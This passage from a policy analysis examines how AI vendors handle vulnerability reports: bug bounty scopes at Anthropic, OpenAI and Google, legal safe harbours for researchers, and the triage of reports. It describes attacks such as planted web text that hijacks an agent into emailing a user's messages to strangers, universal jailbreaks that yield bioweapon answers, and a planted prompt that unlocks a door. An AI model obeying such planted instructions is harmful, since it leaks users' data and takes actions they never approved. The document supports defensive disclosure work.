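Piao and colleagues sorted the vendors into three profiles. They called 46 of them "proactive" because these vendors tell researchers what to do with AI flaws. Nine of the 46, including Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, explain in some detail what they accept, and several supply testing guides or sample cases. Another 29, such as Amazon, Apple and Nvidia, add AI products or flaws to their existing lists with little explanation. The other eight send AI issues to a separate, unpaid channel. OpenAI was in this group, though it has since opened a paid safety programme.

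The largest profile is "silent", with 115 vendors that take reports but have not updated their policies for AI. Silent vendors may still fix AI flaws. For example, the coding tool vendor Cursor did not mention AI flaws in its policy, but it had patched a prompt injection that let an attacker run code through its agent. Another 49 silent vendors use platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd, whose report forms now have categories for AI flaws, so a researcher can select the right category without knowing whether the vendor wants the report.

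The study labels the remaining 103 vendors "restrictive", which makes them sound more hostile than they are. They include the 96 vendors with no channel for any kind of report, and only seven that explicitly refuse reports about AI. Nubank, a Brazilian bank, called its refusal temporary. The totals also don't quite reconcile, since the 46 proactive and seven refusing vendors add up to 53, but only 48 vendors have policies that mention AI risks.

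### How the policies compare with incidents and research

The same study compared the policies with 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures that relies heavily on press reports. Discrimination and toxic content made up 26% of the incidents and misinformation another 15%, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports about such problems. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft covered model theft and adversarial examples (inputs altered to make a model err) at length, but these and related problems made up less than a tenth of the incidents.

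The flaws studied in academic security research are closer to those covered by the policies than to those seen in the incidents. Over half of the conference papers in the comparison dealt with attacks on models, such as poisoning and extraction. Vendors were often slow to add the attacks that researchers had published to their policies. Academics published the first model extraction attack in 2016, but no vendor put such attacks in scope until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. The response to prompt injection was quicker. In 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT appeared, the project management software company Asana said it would consider reports of prompt injection.

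The evidence doesn't show that companies are looking for the wrong flaws. Journalists notice when a chatbot insults people or invents a scandal, but they rarely hear about data leaks that engineers routinely fix, and a thief who copies a model has no reason to announce it. Companies may also handle offensive answers through user feedback and internal testing, which the researchers couldn't observe.

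The study has other limits, most of which are acknowledged in the paper. It covers the larger vendors on Gartner's lists and may not describe small firms that build on someone else's model. It could not examine private bounties. It relied on published wording, which does not always match what a company does when it receives a report. Its record of policy changes ends in August 2025, before Google rewrote its AI rules and OpenAI launched its Safety Bug Bounty.

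### Why companies exclude model behaviour

In the policies that Piao and colleagues read, the most common reason for excluding an AI flaw was that it had no demonstrated security impact. Eight vendors gave this reason. Seven said the behaviour was expected, five said nobody could reproduce it reliably, four accepted the risk as low, and two said they could not patch it.

Brown and Jaycox (2024) explained in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* that a jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session. This argument about impact works well for trivial jailbreaks, since someone who tricks a chatbot into swearing is usually the only person who sees the result. It is much weaker for a jailbreak that produces working instructions for a weapon, because the people at risk are outside the session and never agreed to the risk.

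When companies call a behaviour expected, they often mean that it follows from the product's design. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* describe abuse risks as "often inherent to product features", a phrase the Edinburgh study uses in its title. For example, a model that can write a persuasive charity appeal can also write a persuasive scam. Google chose to keep such features and add protections against misuse at scale, which is reasonable for a writing tool. But if an email agent sometimes obeys strangers and sends them a user's messages, the user is harmed just as much whether or not the company expected it.

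Reported behaviour can be hard to reproduce. Brown and Jaycox of Google wrote that even with a clear video of the behaviour, they may not know whether they are testing it wrongly, the report is mistaken, or the behaviour occurs about once in a hundred tries. Closely related models can also respond differently to the same input, and a fault may disappear and return as the company adjusts the model.

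OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty covers planted text that hijacks a user's agent only if the attack works at least half the time. This threshold gives researchers a clear target, but it measures how easily staff can confirm an attack better than it measures harm. If planted text on a web page works one time in five and 1,000 people's agents read the page, it would hijack about 200 of them and still fall short of the threshold.

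The hardest argument to answer is that a company can't patch the flaw. Brown and Jaycox say that any model may have an infinite number of jailbreaks, and that preventing them all may be "completely infeasible". They also found it hard to decide when two jailbreaks were the same, which matters for a bounty that pays only the first reporter. Both points are stronger reasons not to pay for reports than not to accept them. An unpaid programme doesn't have to decide who gets a reward, and a developer that can't prevent every jailbreak can still block one that is reported. Paying is also possible, since Anthropic's private bounty rewards each "novel" universal jailbreak and so must have some way of telling new ones from duplicates.

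The general objection to all these exclusions is that harm matters more than how it was caused. The Edinburgh researchers illustrate this with SQL injection, an old attack that inserts database commands through a web form. A customer whose private data leaks has lost it whether the attacker used a web form or a language model. This is a strong argument for accepting reports of prompt injections that leak data. It is weaker for jailbreaks and false answers, where the disagreement is about which harms a security programme should handle.

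Google's first year of AI bounties offers some evidence about workload. Google received more than 140 reports on its generative AI products, and about one in six led to a fix or other protection, Brown and Jaycox reported. That was close to the rate across all of Google's bounties. But the programme excluded jailbreaks throughout, so it's unclear from this figure how many useful reports a wider scope would have brought in. Researchers kept asking for a wider scope. Google didn't promise this, but planned grants for selected researchers to study jailbreaks and work out how to assess them.

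### Whether AI flaws need rules of their own

Some companies add their AI products to the list of systems in their existing disclosure policy, on the view that it already covers any AI flaw worth reporting. They treat a leak from an AI product like any other leak, under the same rules on severity and evidence. Piao and colleagues think most vendors take this view, since 82% have no rules specific to AI. Some of those vendors may just have neglected the issue, though, since more than a third of the sample had no channel for any kind of report.

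The opposing view is that AI flaws should have a separate channel with its own evidence requirements, because fixing a fault in a model's behaviour may need new training data and weeks of work by different staff. According to the study, the companies with the most experience of handling reports, such as Google and Microsoft, have written explicit AI rules. This gives the view some support, but those companies also make their own models and have more AI flaws for people to report.

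Transluce, a non-profit outside evaluator of AI systems, draws the line differently in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2026). It treats a flaw as a security vulnerability if the flaw is reproducible, most people would agree it is undesirable, attackers could soon use it to do concrete harm, and a specific fix is feasible. This category includes universal jailbreaks and serious weaknesses in safeguards against cyberattacks or biological weapons. Transluce notifies the developer of these vulnerabilities privately, generally no more than 60 days before publication.

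Most other problems count as behavioural flaws, including flattery, deception and hate speech. Transluce decides case by case whether to warn the developer first. Secrecy may do little good if nobody knows how to fix the problem, and publication may help people choose a safer product. This is the best argument for treating some AI flaws differently, because it is based on what secrecy would achieve.

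Taken literally, however, the requirement for a feasible fix means that a dangerous flaw stops being a vulnerability once engineers give up on repairing it. Universal jailbreaks fit the definition only if blocking one particular jailbreak counts as a fix. A developer writing its own scope would do better to accept reports based on harm and consider the fix when deciding who should handle them.

To cover leaks and unauthorised actions, an existing policy needs little more than a sentence confirming that the AI product is in scope and that prompt injection counts if it causes either. Jailbreaks and outputs need their own instructions, because a researcher can't work out from a list of web flaws what a company wants done with them.

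### How Anthropic, OpenAI and Google draw the line

Anthropic limits its public bounty to vulnerabilities in its "infrastructure and code" and excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations. Its older disclosure policy lists ordinary web flaws as examples and excludes "content issues with model prompts and responses" and adversarial testing of its models. Neither document mentions prompt injection. If planted text makes Claude leak a file, a researcher could fairly call it a flaw in the code around the model, and the person reviewing the report could as fairly call it a content issue. Anthropic could settle this by adding a sentence that says whether such flaws are in scope.

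OpenAI's security bounty rules, as they stood in July 2024, spelled out exclusions at greater length. OpenAI put a warning in capital letters above and below the part on model issues, telling readers to stop and not skim. The rules excluded getting the model to say bad things, write malicious code or pretend to be a computer. They also excluded running Python code inside ChatGPT's sandbox, an isolated area built for that purpose, and described what the inside of the sandbox looks like so that researchers could check whether they had escaped. An issue with the model's content qualified only if it also had a directly verifiable security impact on a service in scope.

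OpenAI's later policy on CVE identifiers (2025) keeps that boundary. It covers flaws that could compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of OpenAI's systems, software or data, and excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and policy bypasses. OpenAI generally gives identifiers only to flaws in software it distributes, so a serious flaw on its servers can be in scope for the bounty and never appear in the CVE catalogue. Pogorelec reported that by November 2026 the bounty's core products included ChatGPT, the coding agent Codex and the API Platform, through which other companies use OpenAI's models.

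OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty covers some problems that fall between security flaws and bad answers. It accepts reports of planted text that hijacks another person's agent and makes it leak information or do something harmful. Quinn names the Atlas browser and Codex among the products covered. OpenAI also accepts reports of agents performing forbidden actions on its own website at scale, model answers that reveal proprietary information about the model's reasoning, and ways to bypass account bans or anti-automation controls. Reports of other harmful actions by an agent must show plausible and material harm.

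This programme still excludes jailbreaks, apart from occasional private campaigns, and anything that merely gets the model to use rude language or repeat information that is easy to find with a search engine. OpenAI may still reward an unlisted flaw if it leads directly to user harm and has a definite remedy. Staff from the safety and security bounties triage the reports and can move them between the two programmes. This is sensible because researchers shouldn't have to know how a company divides its departments.

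Google's rules have changed the most. In its early criteria for AI reports, Google (2023) excluded harmful uses already possible with other tools, such as getting an answer that was already online. In October 2025 it moved AI issues from its abuse programme to a dedicated one. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* quotes Google employees Parsons and Bennett admitting that the scope of AI rewards "wasn't always clear". The new rules have eight categories, led by attacks that change a victim's account or data with a clear security impact.

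The other attacks in scope include leaking sensitive information without the user's approval, stealing a model's parameters and persistently manipulating a victim's AI environment, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Google excludes prompts whose only result is objectionable content, but other prompt injections can qualify, although the same article puts prompt injections out of scope. Google's own examples of qualifying flaws, listed in OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K*, include a planted prompt that makes Google Home unlock a door and another that sends a summary of someone's email to an attacker.

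Google directs complaints about content to the feedback buttons inside its products. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) explain in *How we're securing the AI frontier* that the buttons capture details such as the model version and the user's context, which safety staff need to diagnose the behaviour and retrain the model. This is a good reason to handle false or offensive answers this way, but it is less convincing for a dangerous jailbreak, since the person who found it will probably want a reply and some assurance about who will read the report.

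### Six reports under two policies

The table shows where six invented reports would go under the wording of Anthropic's public bounty and OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty if each company received all six about its own products.

| Report | Anthropic's public bounty | OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can open a database of customer records | In scope | Belongs in the Security Bug Bounty |
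| Hidden text on a web page makes an agent send the user's emails to a stranger, in seven tries out of ten | Unclear, but probably in scope | In scope |
| The chatbot is rude when a user asks it to play a rude character | Out of scope | Out of scope |
| One prompt gets detailed answers to many questions about biological weapons | Out of scope; private bounty or email | Out of scope; private campaign, if one is open |
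| The chatbot gives the wrong year for a treaty | Out of scope | Fits no listed category |
| A storage error lets anyone download the model's weights | In scope | In scope, or moved to the Security Bug Bounty |

The exposed database is the simplest case. OpenAI asks people to use its security programme to report access beyond a user's permissions, and its staff could move the report there if the researcher chose the wrong form.

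The email leak shows why explicit wording is useful. It succeeds seven times in ten, which meets OpenAI's threshold. Anthropic's staff would have to decide whether the fault lay in the product's code or the model's response, though they would probably accept the report because a leak of private email is serious.

Neither company wants reports of the rude answer in these programmes, and accepting them would probably help no one. The wrong year also belongs in ordinary feedback. But if an attacker's document had planted the false date in the assistant's saved memory, so that it kept returning in later conversations, Google's rules on persistent manipulation could cover it. The user would see the same mistake, but the report would now describe someone tampering with her account.

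The universal jailbreak could be the most dangerous of the six, and both public programmes exclude it. The researcher can apply to Anthropic's private bounty for biological threats or send an email. At OpenAI, she can apply to a private campaign if one is running. An exclusion like this needs a link to the right channel beside it, because someone with a method for extracting weapons instructions shouldn't have to search a help centre for the address.

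Anthropic's rules forbid researchers from downloading or keeping any data they access, so they may not download the weights to prove the storage error, even though that would be the most convincing proof. The file's name, size and location should be enough for an engineer to confirm the problem.

A company can try the same exercise before it publishes a policy by giving two employees the draft and half a dozen invented reports to sort separately. If they disagree about a report, outsiders will too, and the company should rewrite that part of the scope.

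## Authorising research and protecting researchers

A researcher who changes one number in a web address and sees a stranger's conversation may have broken the law before reporting the flaw. Computer misuse laws depend on whether the owner authorised the access, and in this case the owner had not. A disclosure policy can give that permission in advance, but it removes only some of the researcher's risks.

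### The legal risks

In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) applies to people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed their authorisation. Prosecutors can bring charges under the Act, and the computer's owner can sue. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed their authorisation when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, but not when they use permitted access for a forbidden purpose. A stranger's saved conversation is plainly off limits. The Act is harder to apply to a jailbreak that researchers type into their own account, though the question remains open.

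The UK's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* also makes unauthorised access an offence. The Act is purely criminal law, so it gives British companies no right to sue that they could waive.

Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. It isn't clear whether a model's safeguards count as such measures. Companies can sue under this section too. A wilful violation for commercial advantage or private gain can be a crime, and bounties might count as private gain.

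Most researchers are more likely to run into the provider's own rules. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited jailbreaking. It also reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended some accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist, without warning or explanation, who had shown that its image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". Lost subscriptions soon add up to hundreds of dollars, and suspended researchers also lose accounts they need for other work.

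| Risk | Who can act on it | What the company can do |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access | Prosecutors and, in the US, the system's owner | Authorise the testing and give up its own claim |
| Circumvention under the DMCA | Companies and copyright owners; prosecutors in some cases | Give up its own claim |
| Breach of the provider's terms | The company | Waive the terms for research |
| Loss of the account | The company | Promise not to suspend it, or to restore it |
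| Illegal output, or harm to other people's data and systems | Prosecutors, regulators and the people affected | Very little |

The last row matters more for AI than for websites. Longpre and colleagues point out that knowingly getting a model to produce certain content, especially images and video, can be illegal in some places even when done for testing.

Written authorisation, shown in the first row, is the most useful thing a company can offer. A company cannot waive a criminal law, but access is only unauthorised if the owner hasn't allowed it. Written authorisation therefore weakens a prosecutor's case as well as ending the company's own, while a promise not to sue, without authorisation, ends only the company's case.

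### Anthropic's safe harbour, condition by condition

Anthropic's disclosure policy and its public bounty contain the same promise not to sue, in identical words. The promise covers only research that, in the company's "sole determination", was a good-faith effort to find and disclose vulnerabilities under the policy. The other conditions are in the sentence after the promise and in the research guidelines.

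Anthropic decides for itself whether a researcher acted in good faith, which protects it from someone who follows every rule while preparing an attack. It says it will generally presume good faith if a researcher follows the guidelines, but she learns its decision only after she has done the work, and the policy offers no appeal. IBM (2025) instead defines good-faith research in its policy by the purpose of the testing, the care taken to avoid harm and how the results are used. A researcher who disagrees with IBM's judgement can cite that definition.

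Anthropic allows a researcher to exploit a flaw only as far as is "minimally required to reasonably prove" that it exists. This limit protects customers, but it is unclear how much testing it permits. Suppose a researcher changes a number in a web page's URL and sees a stranger's conversation. This proves that the page has a flaw but doesn't show whether the flaw exposes every conversation. Changing the number again would help to answer that question but might break the rule. The safest course is to stop and ask Anthropic, which provides a contact address for such questions.

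The ban on keeping data has a similar gap, because Anthropic also asks for screenshots and recordings as evidence, and a screenshot of a stranger's conversation is retained data. A researcher can often avoid this by opening two accounts and showing that one can read the other's conversations.

Reports must be unconditional and free of extortion or threats, which leaves some doubt about deadlines. Researchers commonly write that they will publish in 90 days, but a company's lawyer could call that date a condition. Anthropic asks reporters to mention any plans to publish, so naming a date can hardly be a threat in itself. It doesn't explain how it would treat a date that the researcher refuses to move.

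Anthropic also excludes people on US or other sanctions lists, and residents of any country that the US government "has sanctioned". US law forbids Anthropic to pay some people, but the exclusion also appears in the unpaid policy, and where someone lives has no bearing on their good faith. The wording could cover countries under only narrow US sanctions. A student in one of them can still send a report but can't count on the promise.

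The weakest point is the requirement to comply with all applicable laws. Anthropic never states in either document that testing under the policy is authorised. Without authorisation, the testing may be unlawful, in which case the researcher has failed a condition of the safe harbour. Anthropic surely doesn't intend this, and could fix it by adding one sentence that authorises the testing.

The promise also covers only legal action. Anthropic does not promise to keep the researcher's account open or to speak up for her if someone else sues. It may change the policy at any time. Reports submitted before a change stay under the old version, but a researcher who is still testing has no such assurance. GitHub goes further on several of these points. It promises not to pursue civil or criminal action, or notify the police, over accidental or good-faith violations of its policy, and it grants a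 limited exemption from its site rules. Before sharing even anonymous details of a report with an affected third party, it tells the researcher and gets the third party's commitment not to take legal action against her.

### Why ordinary clauses miss AI testing

To show that a model's safeguards fail, a researcher has to obtain an answer that the usage rules forbid anyone to seek. Website testers, by contrast, can usually demonstrate a flaw without breaking the rules that ordinary customers agree to. A safe harbour that doesn't waive the usage rules therefore leaves the AI researcher in breach of contract, even if everyone accepts that she meant well.

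The scope of Anthropic's disclosure policy causes a second problem. Anthropic promises protection only for research that follows the policy, which excludes adversarial testing of its models but invites emailed reports of jailbreaks. A researcher could reasonably conclude that Anthropic wants reports of jailbreaks but hasn't authorised her to look for them.

Anthropic does give that permission to participants in its private bounty for biological jailbreaks, who may use their test copy of the model only for "authorized red-teaming activities". OpenAI similarly selects and commissions members of its testing network, and some may work only five to ten hours a year, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. Invitations work well for people who get one, but they don't help a researcher whom the company has turned down or one who wants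 to study a harm the company hasn't asked about.

A company might describe unwelcome testing as hacking. According to Longpre and colleagues, OpenAI made that allegation about the *New York Times*'s research into its model when it sought to dismiss the newspaper's copyright lawsuit. The newspaper was an opponent in court, so the episode is weak evidence of how OpenAI would treat an academic, but it would still worry a cautious university lawyer.

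### The 2024 proposal for two safe harbours

In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies make two voluntary commitments to good-faith research, one about lawsuits and one about accounts. Both would cover research into any behaviour that a company's usage policy prohibits, including jailbreaks, hate speech and misinformation as well as security flaws.

Under the legal safe harbour, a company would treat research that followed its disclosure policy as authorised under the CFAA. It would make no DMCA claim against the researcher, waive any terms that conflicted with the research, and make it known that she had acted in good faith if someone else sued her. The company would not have sole discretion to decide who had acted in good faith. The researchers who proposed the safe harbour called this the most important condition, and named Meta and Anthropic as companies that had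 reserved that discretion.

The technical safe harbour would protect researchers' accounts. A company would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers, and would restore any account it had wrongly suspended. It could not refuse research because the results might be against its interests. Since a company can't easily tell a researcher from an attacker, the proposal offered two ways to share that judgement. Universities or non-profits could vet researchers beforehand and take responsibility for any misuse traced to their access keys, or the company could run an open appeals process after a suspension. Of the seven companies examined, only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney showed any sign of an appeals process at the time.

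The evidence for the proposal was partly informal. The paper's account of researchers' fears came from conversations among the authors and their colleagues, and they acknowledged that this left out people whom the risks had deterred altogether. They also withheld the details of most suspensions to protect the researchers involved. The paper shows convincingly that suspensions happened, but doesn't show how often.

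In response to an early draft by Longpre and colleagues, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though Longpre and colleagues still found the limits unclear. In June 2024, *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) made the case for safe harbours to US policymakers. By February 2025, Klyman, Longpre and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, had found no major developer that offered comprehensive protection. A larger group of 34 experts renewed the call for safe harbours that year. One of them, writing for the bounty platform Bugcrowd, warned that people who find AI flaws often keep quiet or share them informally, so the companies that could fix the flaws never learn of them.

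### HackerOne's safe harbour for AI research

HackerOne's Gold Standard Safe Harbor of 2022 provides standard wording for conventional security research. On 20 January 2026, HackerOne launched a counterpart, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor (HackerOne, 2026). A company that adopts it agrees to recognise good-faith AI research as authorised, refrain from legal action and grant a limited exemption from restrictive terms of service. It also agrees to support researchers if third parties bring claims over authorised work. These commitments resemble the legal part of the 2024 proposal, which HackerOne cites, but the launch terms contain no equivalent of the proposal's promise to protect accounts.

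The protection covers only AI systems that the adopting company owns or controls, and the company gives up only its own claims. An analyst quoted in MSSP Alert's *HackerOne Addresses the Thorny Issue of Security Testing AI Systems* was therefore too hopeful in expecting it to shield security firms from much of their AI liability.

Unlike Anthropic's policy, HackerOne's guidance on both safe harbours says that neither side should decide alone whether the researcher acted in good faith. If they can't agree, they should look to common practice in security research. The guidance also says that a company can't withdraw the protection retroactively. Nor should the protection depend on the researcher accepting terms when she submits a report, because that leaves it unclear whether her earlier testing was covered. This last point would help the woman with the web address. Anthropic's bounty requires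 researchers to register test accounts with a HackerOne email address and label their traffic, and someone who finds a flaw by accident will have done neither.

However, adopting a safe harbour doesn't change a programme's scope. A company could display the AI badge and still leave its chatbot off the list of systems that researchers may test.

It's hard to tell who has adopted the AI version. HackerOne named no adopters at launch, although it listed Anthropic among its customers. In HackerOne's records for 7 May 2026, Anthropic's retiring unpaid programme had the Gold Standard switched on and the AI setting blank, while its new public bounty had both blank. HackerOne switches on the Gold Standard by default for new programmes, so Anthropic may have opted out, or the record may have been incomplete on the bounty's first day. If Anthropic did opt out, researchers lost the stronger standard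 promise that had accompanied its own wording. Researchers should check the programme's page for the badge before they start.

Even the older standard is far from universal. pwnkit's *HackerOne Program Audit* (2026) found that 171 of the 590 programmes visible to one researcher's account (29%) had adopted it. The figure is only a rough guide, because pwnkit makes an automated testing tool and keeps its underlying data private.

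Permission has to cover a researcher's tools as well as the targets. In the same audit, pwnkit counted 131 programmes that banned automated testing, 198 that discouraged or restricted it, 259 that did not mention it and only two that expressly allowed it. A text-matching program sorted the policies and probably misread some, but a researcher who plans to use an AI agent to test a company's systems should ask first.

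### The law at the end of 2026

The US Justice Department announced in 2022 that "good-faith security research should not be charged" under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. It defines such research as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the findings mainly to improve security or safety. This charging policy applies only to federal prosecutors, so it doesn't stop a state prosecutor from bringing charges or a company from suing, and the department can change it without Congress.

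The policy also refers to security flaws, which leaves out some AI research. Its definition probably covers a researcher who makes an agent leak someone's email, but may not cover one who shows that a chatbot gives worse medical advice to one ethnic group. HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". HackerOne had asked the department for guidance on AI but had received none when it launched its own framework.

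Under US copyright law, the Librarian of Congress can exempt certain uses from the DMCA's ban on circumvention every three years, on the advice of the US Copyright Office. An exemption for security research already exists, and researchers petitioned for another to cover research on bias and other problems in generative AI. In October 2024 the Office advised against it and the Librarian refused it. The Office concluded that the obstacles researchers described came mainly from companies' control of their platforms, through terms of service and account bans, and that an exemption wouldn't remove them. This means that companies can remove much of the problem themselves.

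The British government has not fully delivered the legal protection it promised security researchers. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, pledged a statutory defence, meaning one written into law, for researchers who meet certain safeguards. In February 2026 HackerOne separately pressed for protection of AI testing and offered the government its AI framework as a model (HackerOne, 2026). That month the opposition also proposed requiring a review of whether a defence to the unauthorised access offence is needed (TheyWorkForYou, *New Clause 18*, 2026).

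The details that emerged in May disappointed researchers. The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* reported, citing people briefed on the plans, that the defence would cover only scanning internet-facing systems. A researcher would have to stop as soon as she identified a vulnerability, before she could confirm it was real. She would also have to be a British national, hold an accreditation that only about 300 people had, and carry out the tests herself. The proposals didn't address testing by AI agents.

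On 9 December 2026, the government repeated its promise of a legal defence that would let "cyber security companies" test organisations' defences without fear of prosecution (Cabinet Office, *Security Minister issues Call to Action at a moment of “national reckoning”*, 2026). According to Martin's *UK launches long-delayed National Cyber Action Plan*, the accompanying plan does not specify who would qualify or on what conditions. Until Parliament legislates, researchers in Britain still depend on the owner's authorisation and the prosecutor's restraint.

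Portugal amended its cybercrime law through Decree-Law 125/2025, published on 4 December 2025, to protect people who help to identify vulnerabilities in good faith, as HackerOne's *A Safer Future for Security Research* explains. The decree came into force on 3 April 2026, according to ECIJA's *New Cybersecurity Legal Framework comes into force in Portugal* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *Portugal Revises Cybercrime Law to Protect Security Researchers* reported that the conditions include not violating protected personal data and not acting for economic advantage. The condition on economic advantage could be a problem for bounty hunters, who would do well to get the company's authorisation too.

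Germany had not settled the matter by August 2026, when its informatics society, the Gesellschaft für Informatik, called in *Zeit zu handeln* for reform and for organisations to treat volunteer researchers better. The accompanying white paper, *Reform des Computerstrafrechts* (Petersen, Dönnebrink and colleagues, 2026), lists criminal, trade secret and copyright provisions among the laws that affect researchers. British industry groups name Germany among the countries with less restrictive rules than Britain's, so German researchers' complaints suggest that even less restrictive rules can hinder research.

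### Why companies hold back

If a company gives open permission to attack its systems, malicious attackers can use that permission as an excuse. Someone caught inside a customer database can claim they were about to report the flaw. The British government reportedly has the same worry about a broad statutory defence. Industry groups reply that no country with looser laws has reported difficulty prosecuting cybercriminals.

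Longpre and colleagues answer that a safe harbour protects conduct, which a court can examine afterwards. Someone who steals data or holds back a flaw to sell it has broken the rules and gets no protection. This argument works well for lawsuits, where there is time to collect evidence, but less well for account suspensions. A request for instructions to make a pathogen looks the same whoever types it, and if the safeguard fails, a later investigation can't undo the disclosure. Developers therefore have good reason to keep the power to block such requests and pause accounts immediately, but much less reason to refuse an explanation, an appeal or the return of an account.

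Companies are also right to limit what they promise, because they cannot bind a prosecutor, a foreign government, a cloud supplier or the customer whose messages the researcher read. Promising researchers "no legal consequences" would be more dangerous than making a narrower promise, because researchers might rely on it.

Authorisation can also benefit the company. HackerOne suggests that it may help distinguish a researcher's access from a data breach that the company must report under privacy law. However, HackerOne calls the law on this point uncertain and sells programmes that use its authorisation wording, so a company should ask its own lawyers before relying on this argument.

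### A weak clause and a stronger one

An invented chatbot company might begin with this:

> We will not take legal action against researchers who, in our opinion, behave responsibly and comply with this policy and all laws. We may withdraw this promise at any time.

A stronger version takes more words:

> We authorise you to test the systems listed here, including by trying to make our models break their usage rules, if you use your own accounts and avoid harming anyone. We waive any of our terms that forbid this testing. We will not sue you for it, claim that you bypassed a technical protection or report you to the police. If you make an honest mistake, you keep this protection as long as you stop and tell us promptly. We may pause your account while we check what happened, but we will give you our reasons within five working days and restore the account if you kept to these rules. If we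 disagree about whether you acted in good faith, an outside reviewer whom we both accept will decide. If someone else takes action against you, we will confirm in writing what we had authorised. We cannot authorise testing of other companies' systems, or acts that are illegal even with our permission. Changes to this promise apply only to testing you begin after we publish them.

If a researcher gets a company's chatbot to explain how to break into a phone and reports the jailbreak, the company can suspend her account the next morning without breaking a promise not to sue her. If its policy also covers account suspensions, it may have to explain the decision within a week and restore her account if she followed the rules.

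## Receiving and checking reports

Legal protection doesn't help researchers who can't find anyone to report to. Staff also have to check whether the reports they receive are true. This is harder for AI products because a flaw may appear on one try and not on the next. Checking reports is also getting harder for all organizations, because AI tools now generate convincing reports of flaws that don't exist.

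### Making the contact easy to find

The easiest way to help researchers find where to report is to publish security.txt, the short file that led the researcher in the opening example to the chatbot company's form. It goes in a folder called ".well-known". The NCSC recommends putting a copy on every domain and subdomain, with an expiry date less than a year away so that nobody relies on an abandoned address.

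Large companies don't always follow this advice. The file on Google's Swiss site expires in April 2030. In June 2026, Anthropic's file had a sensible expiry date at the end of the year, but its policy link led to the older Responsible Disclosure Policy. A researcher who followed the link would read those rules before learning that Anthropic now had a public bounty.

The file can also link to an encryption key, which lets a researcher encrypt an email so that only the company can read it. Google offers a key, while Anthropic uses a web form instead. A secure form protects a report in transit without any effort from the sender. A form is the better choice for a small company, because an encryption key is useful only while someone on the staff has the matching private key and remembers how to use it.

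Few forms accept anonymous reports, although the NCSC recommends accepting them. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and found that only three allowed anonymity: Anthropic's HackerOne form, CERT/CC's form and the AI Incident Database. Staff can't write back to an anonymous researcher with questions, but a company can partly solve this by letting her use her reference number to check a status page and answer questions there.

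The same team consulted 49 experts at 32 organisations and found that many AI researchers didn't know OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels. Developers often have two or three addresses for different kinds of report, adding to the confusion. The team partly blames these problems for the number of jailbreaks that people post on social media. That is plausible, but the evidence comes from conversations, and some people post jailbreaks because they want an audience. A company can easily test its own contact by asking someone outside the security team to find it in five minutes.

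### From acknowledgement to the right team

The NCSC reassures organisations new to vulnerability reports that "You are not under attack". Staff should still take the usual precautions against phishing, because a report comes from a stranger and may have files attached.

The form should issue a reference number automatically, and a person should then reply within the time set in the policy. That person should thank the researcher, ask for any missing information and say when she will hear more. The reply doesn't need to include technical detail or a date for the fix.

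The next step is to check scope, which is easy to rush. GitHub closes reports in its excluded categories as "Not Applicable", which can lower the researcher's standing on HackerOne. AI reports are especially easy to misfile. Under GitHub's *Raising the bar*, a prompt injection is the user's responsibility if the user chose to feed the planted text to an AI tool, but OpenAI might accept a similar attack on one of its agents. Staff should sort reports by what happened rather than by title, because a report headed "jailbreak" may describe leaked emails.

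Staff then try to reproduce the flaw on a test account. The NCSC advises asking the researcher for clarification if her steps don't work. She may have left out a setting she took for granted.

Staff also have to check for duplicates, and searching old reports isn't enough. According to *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026), a substantial share of real fixes never appears in public records. A language model can present a flaw that was fixed this way as a new discovery, and staff won't find the earlier fix in any public record. It may appear in the engineers' change history, so staff need access to that. They should also confirm that the flaw exists in the current version.

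Duplicate jailbreaks are harder to spot, since two prompts with almost no words in common may exploit the same weakness. *MobileCybench* (2026), a test of AI agents that look for flaws in mobile apps, suggests judging reports by what an attack demonstrates rather than what its author claims. It uses "probes", small programs that check whether an attack has broken a stated security rule. A probe for an email assistant could check whether the assistant sent a message to an address the user never approved. Reviewers could then group attacks by result, though two attacks with the same result may still need different fixes. Writing the probes took about 30 hours per app, which is reasonable for a flagship product but too much for a minor one.

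Once staff have confirmed a new flaw, they assign it to whoever can repair it. If a supplier runs the faulty part, the company has to raise the report with the supplier. The NCSC gives each report one of the states below. The last column adds what a researcher would reasonably want to hear at that point.

| State | Meaning | What to tell the researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Open: new | Nobody has confirmed the flaw yet | The reference number and any questions |
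| Open: triaged | The flaw is real and someone is responsible for it | That the company has confirmed it |
| Closed: not applicable | Spam, out of scope or not a vulnerability | The reason, and how to object |
| Closed: duplicate | Someone reported it earlier | When the first report arrived |
| Closed: informative | Useful, but the company won't fix it | Why it accepts the risk |
| Closed: remediated | Fixed | How to retest it |

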